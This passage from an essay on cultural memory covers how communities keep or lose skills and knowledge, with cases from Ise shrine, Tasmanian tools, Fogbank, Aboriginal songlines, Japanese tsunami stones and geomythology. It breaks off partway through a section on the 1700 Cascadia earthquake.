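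The timber needs much longer planning than the carpentry. A rebuilding uses about 12,000 cypress logs, mostly from trees around 200 years old, so the trees began growing about ten rebuildings earlier. Preparing the timber alone takes four years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Japanese Shrine Has Been Torn Down and Rebuilt Every 20 Years* (2013). The shrine's own forests ran short of large trees centuries ago, and builders had to bring cypress from other regions. In the 1920s the shrine began a 200-year replanting programme to grow trees for carpenters eight generations later, and the programme supplied part of the timber for the 2013 rebuilding.

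### What the interruption changed

The rebuilding of the shrine at Ise stopped for more than a century, though it is sometimes described as an unbroken tradition of 1,300 years. Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, dates the gap from 1463 to 1585. The imperial court could not pay for the work during the civil wars of that period, and the warlords Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu later helped to fund its revival.

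When carpenters rebuilt the shrine at Ise in 1585, it had gone 122 years without a full rebuilding, so nobody who had worked on the last one could have taught them. Work on other shrines and temples had preserved general woodworking skills, but knowledge particular to Ise must have come from documents, repairs or word of mouth. In an ordinary cycle, carpenters can measure the old sanctuary next door, but after such a long gap they had a much poorer model to copy.

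The design has also changed more recently. *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi* argues that the Shinto revival after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 refined the architecture, and compares today's shrine to a large craft object. In the 20th century, selected master carpenters used parts of outstanding quality. Ise is good evidence that a regularly repeated job can keep skills in use, but these changes make it weak evidence that the building looks as it did in 690.

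A shorter delay followed the Second World War. The state stopped funding shrines after the war, and the rebuilding due in 1949 took place in 1953 with private donations. Yukio Lippit, a historian of Japanese art quoted by The Independent, counts this delay and the civil wars as the only two interruptions. The next rebuilding is due in 2033. Woodcutters felled the first ceremonial cypresses for it in June 2025, and the project is expected to cost about US$390 million.

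### Yearly work in Peru and England

A community can make a job easier to remember by doing it every year. The Q'eswachaka is a rope bridge of woven grass, nearly 30 metres long, across a gorge of the Apurímac river in southern Peru. Each June, four Quechua-speaking communities replace it, using methods that go back to the Inca. Families twist grass into thin cords, which teams combine into thicker ropes and then into the main cables. They pull the cables across the gorge and cut the old bridge loose. Specialist builders then work from both banks towards the middle, weaving the sides and floor, while a ritual specialist makes offerings to the earth and the mountains.

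The work takes about three days, and a festival follows. A child who starts by helping to twist cords can see the whole process dozens of times before taking charge of any of it. Every family contributes, so the basic skill is widely shared, but the final weaving depends on a few experts.

The communities did not replace the grass bridge in 2020, during the pandemic, and it collapsed in March 2021. The grass could not last two years without maintenance, but the builders easily remembered what to do and built a new bridge that June. Drivers can use a modern bridge nearby, so people now keep up the old one mainly for its own sake, which makes the tradition depend less on traffic and more on people continuing to value it.

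Maintaining the Uffington White Horse takes far less skill. The figure is about 110 metres long and lies on a hillside in southern England, formed by trenches packed with white chalk. Archaeologists dated the soil in the 1990s and concluded that people made the horse between about 1400 and 550 BC. Grass and soil would cover it within a few decades if nobody cleaned it, so people must have kept cleaning it for at least 2,500 years, or 100 generations.

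In the 18th and 19th centuries, local people scoured the horse every several years and held a fair with games each time. Today the National Trust, a conservation charity, organises volunteers who weed the figure and hammer in fresh chalk. They can learn the job in minutes because the existing outline shows them where to work. Small errors can still build up, and the Trust recently widened parts of the head and neck that had narrowed. The scouring has preserved the figure, but nobody knows what it originally meant.

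### The Polar Inuit and their kayaks

People can forget how to make something even if they remember what it was and badly need it. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how this happened to the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew most about making tools. By custom, the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, so they also lost tools they could have copied.

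When the explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes wintered there in 1853 and 1861, the group had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch fish. The group remembered these tools but could not make them. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the plentiful fish in local streams.

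In about 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Their new kayaks were at first large and wide, like those of Baffin Island, and came to resemble the slimmer kayaks of west Greenland only over the next half-century. This is good evidence that they learned the design from the migrants.

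The epidemic may not have caused all the losses. The explorer John Ross, who met the group in 1818, reported that they had no boats, so they may have given up kayaks before it struck. Thick sea ice or a shortage of wood could have contributed. But they quickly adopted the tools in the 1860s, which makes it hard to argue that they had no use for them. They regained the craft through contact with another group that still practised it, a backup that their own community could not provide.

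### Why a smaller population might lose difficult skills

The Polar Inuit appear to have lost several skills abruptly. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that skills can also fade slowly when too few people learn from each other. He tried to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, which people had reached from mainland Australia by about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

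By the time Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these plus hundreds more. Bone tools had once been common in Tasmania. At one site there was one bone tool for every three stone tools about 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones also vanished from Tasmanian sites around 3,800 years ago. Over the same period, stone tools gradually improved.

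Unlike the model of several cultural parents, in which a person either has an item or lacks it, Henrich's model measures how well people perform a skill. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- α is the typical loss in copying. It is larger for skills that are hard to learn.
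- β is the spread of the learners' results. A large spread gives more chance of an exceptional success.
- N is the number of people who learn from each other, and ln N is its natural logarithm.

The formula comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the side of high skill. If the most common skill level is *a*, the average is *a* + 0.577β and the best of N people is expected to reach *a* + β(0.577 + ln N), which is β ln N above the average. Learners who copy that person typically fall short by α, but the long tail of good results raises their average by 0.577β. The change in average skill is therefore β ln N − α + 0.577β.

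Skill holds steady when the change is zero. Solving for N gives the smallest population that can maintain it:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The required number is e^6.423, or about 620 people, if α/β is 7, and e^8.423, or about 4,550, if α/β is 9. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number by about 2.7.

Henrich estimated N for Tasmania from a total population of about 4,000. Men and women did different work, and children and older people were unlikely to be learning new methods, which left about 800 learners for a given skill. The table compares that figure with a network of 4,000 learners, chosen here as an example of a larger connected population.

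| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.7β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.7β |

When the network shrinks, the easiest of these skills keeps improving, but more slowly, while the middle one goes from improving to declining. This is how Henrich explains why stone tools improved while other equipment was lost. It would also explain why inventions did not bring the lost tools back. A gifted person might make a good fishing net, but if learners could not copy it well enough, the improvement would disappear again.

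The number of people needed depends enormously on α/β, and Henrich had no measurements of it for any real tool. He hoped archaeologists would estimate it by experiment. Until they do, the formula can show only that population size might matter, not that 800 people were too few to make a particular net.

### Had Tasmanians really lost anything they needed?

Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, objected that Aboriginal Tasmanians seem to have had tools good enough for what they were doing. In Read's view, people drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or which technology they use, not because they lack an expert to copy. Read also distinguished the physical skill a task needs from knowledge of how to do it effectively, and argued that people consider how long a skill takes to learn.

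Henrich had partly anticipated this objection by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where foragers lived in a similar but colder maritime climate. They used bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and bark canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it less likely that such equipment was useless in Tasmania simply because the coast was cold, but the two places may have differed in many ways besides the number of learners.

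Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006) that he had always meant "skill" to include knowledge. Read had also criticised the unrealistic assumption that everyone can find and copy the best person on the island. Henrich answered that this assumption makes skills easier to maintain. If people can copy only the best person nearby, the effective number of learners is smaller and losses become more likely.

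He also pointed to a version of the model in which only a share *p* of learning comes from the best person and the rest comes from parents. This multiplies the change in skill by *p*, so skills rise or fall more slowly but the threshold stays the same. That holds only if children copy their parents with no loss on average. If they lose as much as other learners do, the threshold becomes e^((α/β − 0.577)/*p*). With half of learning from parents and α/β at 7, that is about 380,000 people instead of 620. No island of foragers could have kept such a skill, so either real values of α/β are much lower or people learn in a different way.

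In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) centre their criticism on how people learn. They found no link between population size and skill in simulations where people copied only their parents or the most common behaviour. When people copied at random, a link appeared only within a certain range of population sizes. Many studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents and that other teachers become more important later. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a population that loses experts can practise more, or accept a smaller catch and keep using nets.

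Their strongest objection is that bone points, the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, were easy to make. A person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. If Tasmanians had lost their hardest skills because fewer people were left to learn them, bone points should have been among the last to go. Henrich suggested that some bone tools were used to make warm clothing, in which case their loss might reflect the loss of a harder craft, but the clothing has not survived to test this.

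The evidence about fishing is also disputed. Some archaeologists think the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in later layers after fish bones stop. He added that even if Tasmanians had never fished, that would still need an explanation.

Vaesen and colleagues then looked at eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two supported an effect of population size: a study of 10 groups in Oceania and a study of 45 small-scale food-producing societies. Larger societies also have more specialists, and neither study allowed for that. Four of the other six studies found that complex technology was linked only with environmental risk.

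Henrich and several colleagues replied later in 2016 that what matters is how many people learn from each other, which a count of one ethnic group can miss. This is a fair point, because the Polar Inuit regained their tools from outsiders. But it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody can count how many people learned from each other in prehistory. So far, Tasmania is weak evidence for the general claim that small populations lose complex skills.

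### Testing group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of counting prehistoric learners. In 2013 Maxime Derex, Marie-Pauline Beugin, Bernard Godelle and Michel Raymond divided 366 men into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Everyone first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, which could earn more. Over 15 rounds, each player chose which to make and could learn from what others in his group had done.

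In the game, larger groups let their skills deteriorate less, improved them more often and were more likely to keep both the arrowhead and the net. This supports Henrich's claim that group size can affect which skills people keep. The researchers assigned the group sizes themselves, so they could rule out differences in climate or food supply. But players got clear scores and could easily see each other's work, whereas a village apprentice may spend years with one master and never be able to compare the work of 16 people.

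Having more people to copy does not always help. In a 2019 experiment with 543 participants, Nicolas Fay and colleagues had successive generations of people make paper aeroplanes after seeing those made by one, two or four people in the previous generation. Flight distance improved over the generations only when people saw the work of one predecessor. Those who saw the work of two or four had access to better planes but seem to have been overwhelmed by the variety. A larger group probably helps most when learners can tell which example is best and have time to study it.

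### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Large, rich organisations can also lose a craft if they stop practising it. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, closed the production line in the 1990s and later needed more to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happened.

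In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, identified Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks. The agency had kept few records of how the material was made, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Workers had dismantled the old factory, apart from a small pilot plant. Fewer than 20 years had passed since the material was last made, well within a working life. The limit in the table at the start of this section is optimistic because people change jobs and retire, and an employer may not replace them if there is no work.

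NNSA planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to look for a substitute for Fogbank. It carried out none of these plans properly. The factory opened about a year late, after disputes over safety rules. The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003, though some work resumed in 2004. Managers put off developing the substitute until 2007, partly because they were confident that NNSA could make Fogbank again. After an earlier refurbishment, the agency had already written that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

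In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and factories but still finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited

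NNSA maintains that it "did not lose the recipe", in a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency says that any new production line for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but accepts that retirements made the task harder. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an organisation can keep a recipe and still lose the ability to make it work. GAO also blames poor management for much of the delay, so lost knowledge does not account for the full $69 million.

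Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the nuclear parts of the warhead, explained further in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". One of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential. Modern cleaning removed it, and the new material came out wrong until scientists worked out what was missing. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete set of their notes might have left it out. Like manioc cooks who leave their dough to sour, they had followed a method without knowing why it worked. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns for disarmament, points out on its page *Curating the Stockpile* that officials had used the Fogbank problem to argue for designing new warheads, when the solution was to put more effort into relearning how to make the old material.

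## Landmarks, place names and appointed keepers

When the workers who had made Fogbank retired, much of their knowledge was lost. Communities can reduce this risk by tying knowledge to places, which outlast any one person, or by giving certain people a duty to remember it and check that others have learned it properly. Many Aboriginal Australian groups use both methods.

### Songs that follow a route

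A songline is the route an ancestral being took across the land, together with the songs about what happened at each site. At one site the being may have made a waterhole, and at another left a people and their language. *Australian Aboriginal techniques for memorization* (Reser, Simmons and colleagues, 2021) lists law, land use, astronomy and navigation among the subjects of these stories. People also express them in dances and paintings.

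The verses of a songline follow the order of its sites, so a singer who walks the route sees a certain rock, remembers the verse about it, and is led by that verse to the next site. If nobody has a verse for a site, the singers know they have lost one. Travellers can also use the verses to find the next waterhole in unfamiliar country, and they will soon discover if two verses have changed places. People therefore test part of a songline regularly by using it, which they don't do with a tsunami warning.

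However, the land can only show that a verse is missing or out of order. If singers gradually turned the story of a flood in a bay into one about a giant fish, there would still be a verse for the bay, so the change could go unnoticed. People can also infer events from landmarks that nobody saw form. *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast* (Nunn and Reid, 2015) mentions Australian craters that people link to falling meteors, although the craters formed hundreds of thousands of years ago, before anyone lived there.

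### A test with butterfly names

Reser and colleagues tested a place-based Aboriginal method on 76 new medical students at Monash University in Australia. The students had ten minutes to memorise 20 butterfly names and five minutes to write them down. The researchers had assigned them at random to three groups, which then spent the next half hour differently:

- **Aboriginal method.** An Aboriginal teacher walked the students around a rock garden and told a story that linked each name to a rock, plant or slab.
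- **Memory palace.** The students learned a classical European technique, in which a person imagines a familiar room and places each item somewhere in it.
- **No training.** The students watched a documentary.

Everyone then studied the list again and took a second test. After a 20-minute break they took a third, without seeing the list again.

| Group | Students without a perfect score at first who got one in the second test |
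|---|---|
| Aboriginal method | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Memory palace | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| No training | 6 of 17 (35%) |

According to the paper, the Aboriginal method made a perfect score almost three times as likely, based on comparing the 63% with the 22% of all students who had perfect scores before any training. The untrained group is a fairer comparison, because those students also saw the list twice. Students who used the Aboriginal method were less than twice as likely as that group to get a perfect score, and with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance.

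The clearest result was that students who had walked around the garden made far fewer mistakes in the order of the names, although nobody had asked them to remember it. A songline should help people remember order in this way. But the teacher had given these students a finished story, while the memory palace group had to invent their own links, so the story may have helped more than the walk.

Most students did so well in the first test that Reser and colleagues say they cannot rank the two methods. The study also provides little evidence about lasting memory. Only eight students came back six weeks later, and the three who had learned the Aboriginal method did no better than the two with no training.

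### Did people build monuments to help them remember?

In *The Memory Code* (2016), Lynne Kelly, an Australian science writer and researcher, applies the idea to prehistoric monuments. She argues that when people settled and stopped travelling between the sites in their songs, they built substitutes close to home. In her view, experts could have moved around the circle at Stonehenge, performing part of the community's knowledge at each stone.

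Archaeologists usually explain Stonehenge in other ways. Its builders aligned it with the midsummer sunrise and midwinter sunset, and people buried the cremated remains of dozens of the dead there. Mike Parker Pearson, who led excavations in the area, interprets it as a monument to ancestors. Kelly could also be right, because people may have recited their history there, but excavation can't recover what they recited. Her theory predicts a series of distinct positions in a fixed order, but almost any stone circle or row of posts has those.

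The evidence is better for memory objects that people were still using when researchers studied them. Among the Luba, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, trained experts recited the history of their kings while touching the beads and carvings on a wooden board called a *lukasa*. Their accounts varied with the expert and the occasion, so the board prompted a recitation without fixing its content.

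### Japan's tsunami stones

An inscription can preserve a message word for word. Japan's national mapping agency had listed 2,384 disaster monuments by September 2025 (Hashimoto 2025, *Natural Disaster Monuments of Tohoku*). In an earlier, much smaller version of the list, 42% of the monuments concerned tsunamis and only 10% dated from before 1850 (Garnier and Lahournat 2022, *Japanese stone monuments and disaster memory*). The oldest known tsunami stone dates from 1380.

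The most famous one stands in Aneyoshi, a hamlet of about a dozen households in Iwate Prefecture. Its inscription tells people not to build homes below it. Residents obeyed, and all their houses survived the tsunami of March 2011, though a mother and her three children from the hamlet died when the wave caught their car elsewhere. Residents put the stone up after a tsunami in 1933, although a news story reposted as Desdemona Despair's *Tsunami-hit towns forgot warnings from ancestors* (2011) calls it centuries old. *A Study of Modern Tsunami Monuments Located in Iwate Prefecture* (Metoki, 2026) points out that they had followed its rule for about 80 years. Like the smong story, it shows that a warning can last about as long as living memory.

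Aneyoshi was also unusual. Fackler (2011) reports in the New York Times's *Aneyoshi Journal* that no other stone in the region has an inscription specifying where to build houses, and that local scholars knew of only a handful of villages that had stayed on high ground. Many other stones list the dead or mark mass graves.

Some place names also record tsunamis. Namiwake, or "Wave's Edge", is three miles inland, where scholars think a tsunami stopped in 1611. Hirakawa, Sato and colleagues (2015), in *Tsunami-derived Place Names in Coastal Miyagi and the 2011 Flood Zone*, counted 68 such names in Miyagi Prefecture. People preserve a place name just by using it, but they can use it every day without thinking about what it means.

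In *The Effect of Tsunami Lore on Losses in the Great East Japan Earthquake*, Kashima, Sato and Imamura tested whether stones and names like these saved lives by comparing death rates in the districts of Iwate, Miyagi and Fukushima that flooded in 2011. Districts with stones or tsunami-related names did not have lower death rates. In Miyagi, districts with stones had higher ones, probably because people had put up stones in the most exposed places. When the researchers adjusted for wave height, stones and names made no significant difference.

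This is good evidence that Aneyoshi was not typical, but it doesn't show that clear instructions are useless, because the study counted memorials to the dead the same way as rules about where to build. Metoki makes a similar criticism of this research group's work, and notes that one of the group's studies counted 24 stones in the city of Rikuzentakata when the source it cited listed only 15.

### Family talk and false reassurance

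For *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (2020), Sato and Imamura asked survivors in two neighbouring cities what they had known and done. Among the 357 households that replied in Rikuzentakata, the odds of having evacuated were about twice as high for people who had often discussed disasters with their families, and 2.6 times as high for those who knew about the 1933 tsunami. Knowing about a tsunami stone made no significant difference.

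In Kesennuma, where 981 households replied, neither family conversations nor knowledge of past tsunamis predicted how early people left. This result isn't directly comparable with the one from Rikuzentakata, which was about whether people evacuated, not when. Both surveys took place more than five years after the tsunami, and neither could include people who had died.

In both cities, people had most often heard about the 1933 tsunami from their parents. They had most often learned about the 1896 tsunami, which struck 115 years before the disaster, from newspapers, books and television. This fits the usual limit of about three generations for ordinary family memory.

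Tradition can also wrongly reassure people that they are safe. A government survey asked survivors what had come to mind when the 2011 earthquake struck. In Iwate, more people recalled hearing that a large tsunami had once reached their area than that none ever had, by a ratio of 1.37 to 1. The reverse was true in Miyagi and Fukushima, where the ratios were 0.39 to 1 and 0.22 to 1.

### Who looks after the stones?

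In August 2023, during the Buddhist festival of the dead, Metoki visited tsunami monuments throughout Iwate to see whether residents still cared for them. *Tsunami Monuments that Link the Present and the Past* (Metoki, 2024) reports signs of care at about 20%, mostly at monuments that honour the dead. Families have a reason to return to these every year with offerings, but not to a stone that only states a rule. This suggests putting practical advice where people already come to mourn.

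Otanabe and Yagi, two districts where nobody died in the 2011 tsunami, had held memorial services for the people they lost in the 1933 tsunami, according to *The Great East Japan Earthquake from the Perspective of Disaster Tradition* (Sato, 2026). This only suggests that the services helped, because the researchers deliberately studied places without deaths, and other places held services too. Otanabe also had a seawall more than 15 metres high.

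A stone can lose its meaning if someone moves it. Hashimoto describes one in Ishinomaki that was moved after 2011 from the foot of a hill to the coast, 450 metres away, and suggests giving each monument a written history. Kitahara, Uhana and Omura found in *Are the Tsunami Stones Still Alive?* that the 2011 tsunami had swept away many of the older stones in Miyagi. Designers of markers for buried nuclear waste have to consider such changes over far longer periods.

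### Stones that appear in a drought

People who pass a tsunami stone every day may stop noticing it. The hunger stones of the river Elbe avoid this problem because the water normally covers them. *Drought reveals ancient 'hunger stones' in European river* (2018) reports that over a dozen appeared in and near the Czech town of Děčín in August 2018. One has a mark from 1616 and a German inscription that means "When you see me, cry." The stones appeared again in the drought of 2022, according to Protothema's *If you can see me, weep* (2022).

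The carvers of hunger stones may have had a technical purpose, although people have traditionally seen the stones as a sign of hard times ahead. In *Low water stage marks on hunger stones*, Elleder, Kašpárek and colleagues (2020) studied a stone in Děčín with marks from 1536 to 2003. They compared the later marks with water-gauge records, which began there in 1851, and found the two rarely differed by more than four centimetres. They conclude that the carvers wanted to record the exact lowest level rather than commemorate a drought.

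The stones are therefore excellent records of past droughts but give limited warning of new ones. By the time one appears, the drought has already begun. It might still alert people to a food shortage months ahead, but the inscription gives no instructions for dealing with it. Changes to the river can also alter what a mark means. Downstream at Magdeburg, the yearly low-water levels fell largely because the Elbe became shorter and deeper around 1816.

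### Relatives who judge the telling

Unlike a stone, a person can correct someone's misunderstanding. Nunn and Reid describe an Aboriginal arrangement that gives this duty to particular relatives. A man teaches his children the stories of his country, the land to which his family belongs. The children of his son's sister then judge whether the son has learned the stories properly, so three generations take part. In Aboriginal English, people often call this the "owner-manager" relationship, in which the owners hold the story and the managers check it.

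Such checks could make a large difference. Suppose a son learns an item correctly 90% of the time and the managers correct nine out of ten mistakes. The item is then passed on correctly 99% of the time, and its chance of surviving 18 generations in a single line rises from 15% to 83%. For an even chance of lasting 300 generations, the managers would have to correct about 98% of mistakes.

This assumes that the managers know the correct version, which is more likely if they have also heard the story from people other than the son's father.

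Nunn and Reid think this system may help explain how some stories could have lasted more than 7,000 years. But they warn against assuming that a custom people follow today existed in the distant past. They also accept that Aboriginal societies do not pass on all memories effectively.

Landowning families have a strong reason to learn the stories, because knowing them helps establish their connection to the land. The Indindji of coastal Queensland still told of Mudaga, an island named for its pencil pines, after the sea had covered it. Nunn and Reid argue that the story could have lasted only as part of a body of knowledge that landowning families deliberately taught. Otherwise, they think, it would have been too vulnerable to "chance link-breaking".

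### Losing the land or the keepers

When people can no longer walk a songline, they lose the landmarks that remind them of it. Colonial authorities in Australia moved many Aboriginal people to missions and reserves, often far from the places in their songs. In South Waziristan, Pakistan, conflict drove many people into cities, and *Keeping their own and integrating the other* reports that people now struggle to recall the local names of medicinal plants. They also have easier access to doctors and pharmacies, so moving away may not be the only reason.

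Sometimes the markers remain but the people around them change. Garnier and Lahournat argue that newcomers to European towns often saw no need to preserve old flood markers, because they did not know what the markers meant.

Restricting knowledge to a few people protects it from careless changes but makes it easier to lose. Suppose that in each generation a keeper has a 20% chance of dying before training a successor. With one keeper at a time, the knowledge has about a 2% chance of lasting 18 generations. With three keepers whose deaths are independent, and enough new pupils to replace any who die without a successor, the chance is about 87%. An epidemic could still kill all three at once, as the Polar Inuit's loss of their toolmakers suggests.

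Secrecy makes it harder to have several keepers, and a healer who waits for a suitable pupil may never find one. *Ethnobotanical Study of Traditional Medicinal Plants Used by the Local People*, which covers a district of Ethiopia, attributes the decline of plant knowledge partly to secrecy and partly to young people's unwillingness to learn. Modern schooling and religious change also contribute.

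### Knowledge that disappears with a language

In 2021, Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte analysed 12,495 medicinal uses of plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75% were known in only one language. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* gives an estimate that about 30% of the world's 7,400 languages will be extinct by the end of the century.

The 75% may be too high, because a use can seem unique to one language when nobody has asked speakers of the others about it. The figure also doesn't measure whether the remedies work. And people can keep their knowledge when they change languages, as *The forest of knowledge under global change*, a study of the Amazon, acknowledges. It drew on 76,390 reports of plant use, 57% of them from 156 Indigenous languages, more than half of which are threatened. Its estimate of the possible damage assumes the worst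 case, in which all the knowledge disappears with the language.

Evidence from Papua New Guinea suggests that the assumption is plausible. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* tested secondary-school students and found that those who spoke their Indigenous language well knew much more about local birds and traditional uses of plants. Only 58% of the students were fluent in an Indigenous language, compared with 91% of their parents. Most local plant and animal names have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's main shared language, so a student who switches languages may have no word for a plant that a grandparent used. But students who spend more time in the forest may learn more of the language and more about plants, and communities can lose plant knowledge even while their language is healthy.

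## Testing traditions against dated eruptions, earthquakes and floods

Geomythology is the study of myths as possible records of real geological events. Some researchers in the field believe that certain stories have lasted for hundreds of generations, although some families in Papua New Guinea are losing their names for local plants within one. To test such a claim, researchers need to date the event from evidence other than the story, such as tree rings or a layer of ash. Ballard (2021), in *Transmission's end*, recommends using volcanic eruptions because scientists can date them and many peoples tell stories about them.

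They must then list the details that match and consider how else those details could have entered the story. People may have worked them out from something they could still see, such as a crater, or learned them from traders, missionaries or scientists. The match may also be luck. A matching detail is evidence of memory only if it would be less likely without one:

odds after the match = odds before × P(detail, if people remembered the event) ÷ P(detail, if they did not)

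A story may correctly say that an earthquake struck at night. About half of all earthquakes do, so someone who invented the story would have had an even chance of getting this right, and the match can at most double the odds that the story records the real earthquake. Lowie made the same objection in 1915 about migration legends that named the right direction.

A chance match is harder to rule out when someone starts with a story and looks for an event to fit it. Barbara Mann and Jerry Fields dated the founding of the Iroquois League, an alliance of peoples in what is now New York State, to the afternoon of 31 August 1142, because a tradition links it to an eclipse. Henige (1999), in *Can a Myth Be Astronomically Dated*, disputes this, and most scholars put the founding in the late fifteenth century or later. Total eclipses are rare in any one place, but partial ones happen every few years,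 so a researcher who accepts partial eclipses has many dates to choose from.

The three best-known test cases differ enormously in how long people would have had to remember the event before anyone recorded the story.

| Event | Date | When outsiders recorded the story | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascadia earthquake, Pacific coast of North America | 1700 | 1860 to 1964 | 160 to 264 years (6 to 11 generations) |
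| Kuwae eruption, Vanuatu | About 1450 | 1890 | About 440 years (18 generations) |
| Mount Mazama eruption, Oregon | About 7,600 years ago | 1865 or later | About 7,500 years (300 generations) |

### Henige's case against very old traditions

David Henige, an American historian of Africa, would doubt all three. According to Ballard's talk *Indigenous Oral Traditions and Chronology*, Henige puts the limit for accurate oral memory of an event at about 150 years, or six generations.

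Henige (2009), in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe*, compares an oral tradition to a wiki that anyone can edit and whose earlier versions nobody can recover. According to Henige, the once-common claim that some societies punished reciters' mistakes with death or exile came without sources or any explanation of how anyone would have detected the mistakes.

Henige also points out that tellers die. He cites a simulation in which half of all small lineages disappeared within three generations, and studies of epidemics in the Pacific Northwest that mostly put the death toll above 75%. While writing the article, he accidentally deleted 200 or 300 words and tried to rewrite them half an hour later. He recovered most of the thoughts, but in different words and a different order. He asks why anyone should expect more from people without writing. This is a good argument against word-for-word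 accuracy, but a warning is still useful if only its meaning survives.

His most damaging argument is that these traditions may be contaminated. Most were written down only after the tellers had known literate outsiders for decades. Spanish priests sailed up the Pacific Northwest coast in 1774, and fur traders and missionaries followed. Missionaries usually began with Genesis, which includes Noah's flood. Henry Tate, who collected Tsimshian stories for Franz Boas, even presented some already published stories as oral ones. People also had a legal reason to adapt their traditions, because a tradition could help win a land claim in Canada and New Zealand.

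One of Henige's main targets was Roger Echo-Hawk, a Pawnee historian. In *Ancient History in the New World* (2000), Echo-Hawk argued that an Arikara origin story summarises human history in the Americas from the first settlement to the founding of the Arikara homeland in North Dakota. He wanted scholars to check such stories against archaeology and to treat them as respectable sources, akin to written documents. An American law of 1990 had already allowed oral tradition as evidence for deciding which tribe should receive ancient remains from museums.

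Echo-Hawk was right that nobody should reject a tradition without checking it. But his main example, the Arikara origin story, is very hard to check. In it, the ancestors leave a dark place underground and overcome obstacles on a long journey. This could describe an Arctic winter and a migration from Asia, but origin stories in which people emerge from the ground are common, and almost any people's history includes a long journey.

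In *Islamic Feedback or Ancient Near Eastern Survivals*, a reply to an earlier review by Henige, Lange (2008) argues that a legend can last for centuries if officials act it out at a yearly state festival, and that Henige sees contamination too readily. Lange shows that most of the long king lists in a 1966 book on northern Nigeria were already in print before 1930, although the book's 1930 edition had much shorter lists, which made the longer ones look like later inventions. He also finds 14 Babylonian and Assyrian royal names among the first 33 kings of Kebbi, a state in the same region. Comparing two long lists of names and allowing for changes in sound will produce some matches by chance, and Lange does not calculate how many.

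### The night of 26 January 1700

Stories about the Cascadia earthquake are a better answer to Henige. The Cascadia subduction zone is a fault about 80 kilometres off the coast between Vancouver Island and northern California. It has been quiet since Europeans arrived, so geologists at first assumed it could not produce great earthquakes. They changed their minds after finding "ghost forests" of dead cedars in the estuaries of Washington and Oregon, where the land had suddenly dropped, leaving the trees' roots in salt water. The trees finished growing for 1699 and died before May 1700 (Jefferson Public Radio, 2022).

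Japanese records make it possible to date the North American earthquake to the day. In January 1700 officials and village headmen in Japan noted that the sea had risen although nobody had felt an earthquake. The headman at Miho never found out why, according to Scientific American's *Thunderbird and the Orphan Tsunami*. The waves reached one part of the coast around midnight on 27 January. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Native American Stories expand history* gives their crossing time as about nine and a half hours. The earthquake therefore happened in the early afternoon of 27 January by Japanese time, which was about 9 p.m. on 26 January in North America.

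*Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake* (Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues, 2005) examined 40 Native stories from this coast about shaking or flooding. Nine contained enough information to estimate a date. The researchers assumed that a generation lasts between 15 and 40 years, that nobody remembers events from before the age of five and that nobody lives past 100.

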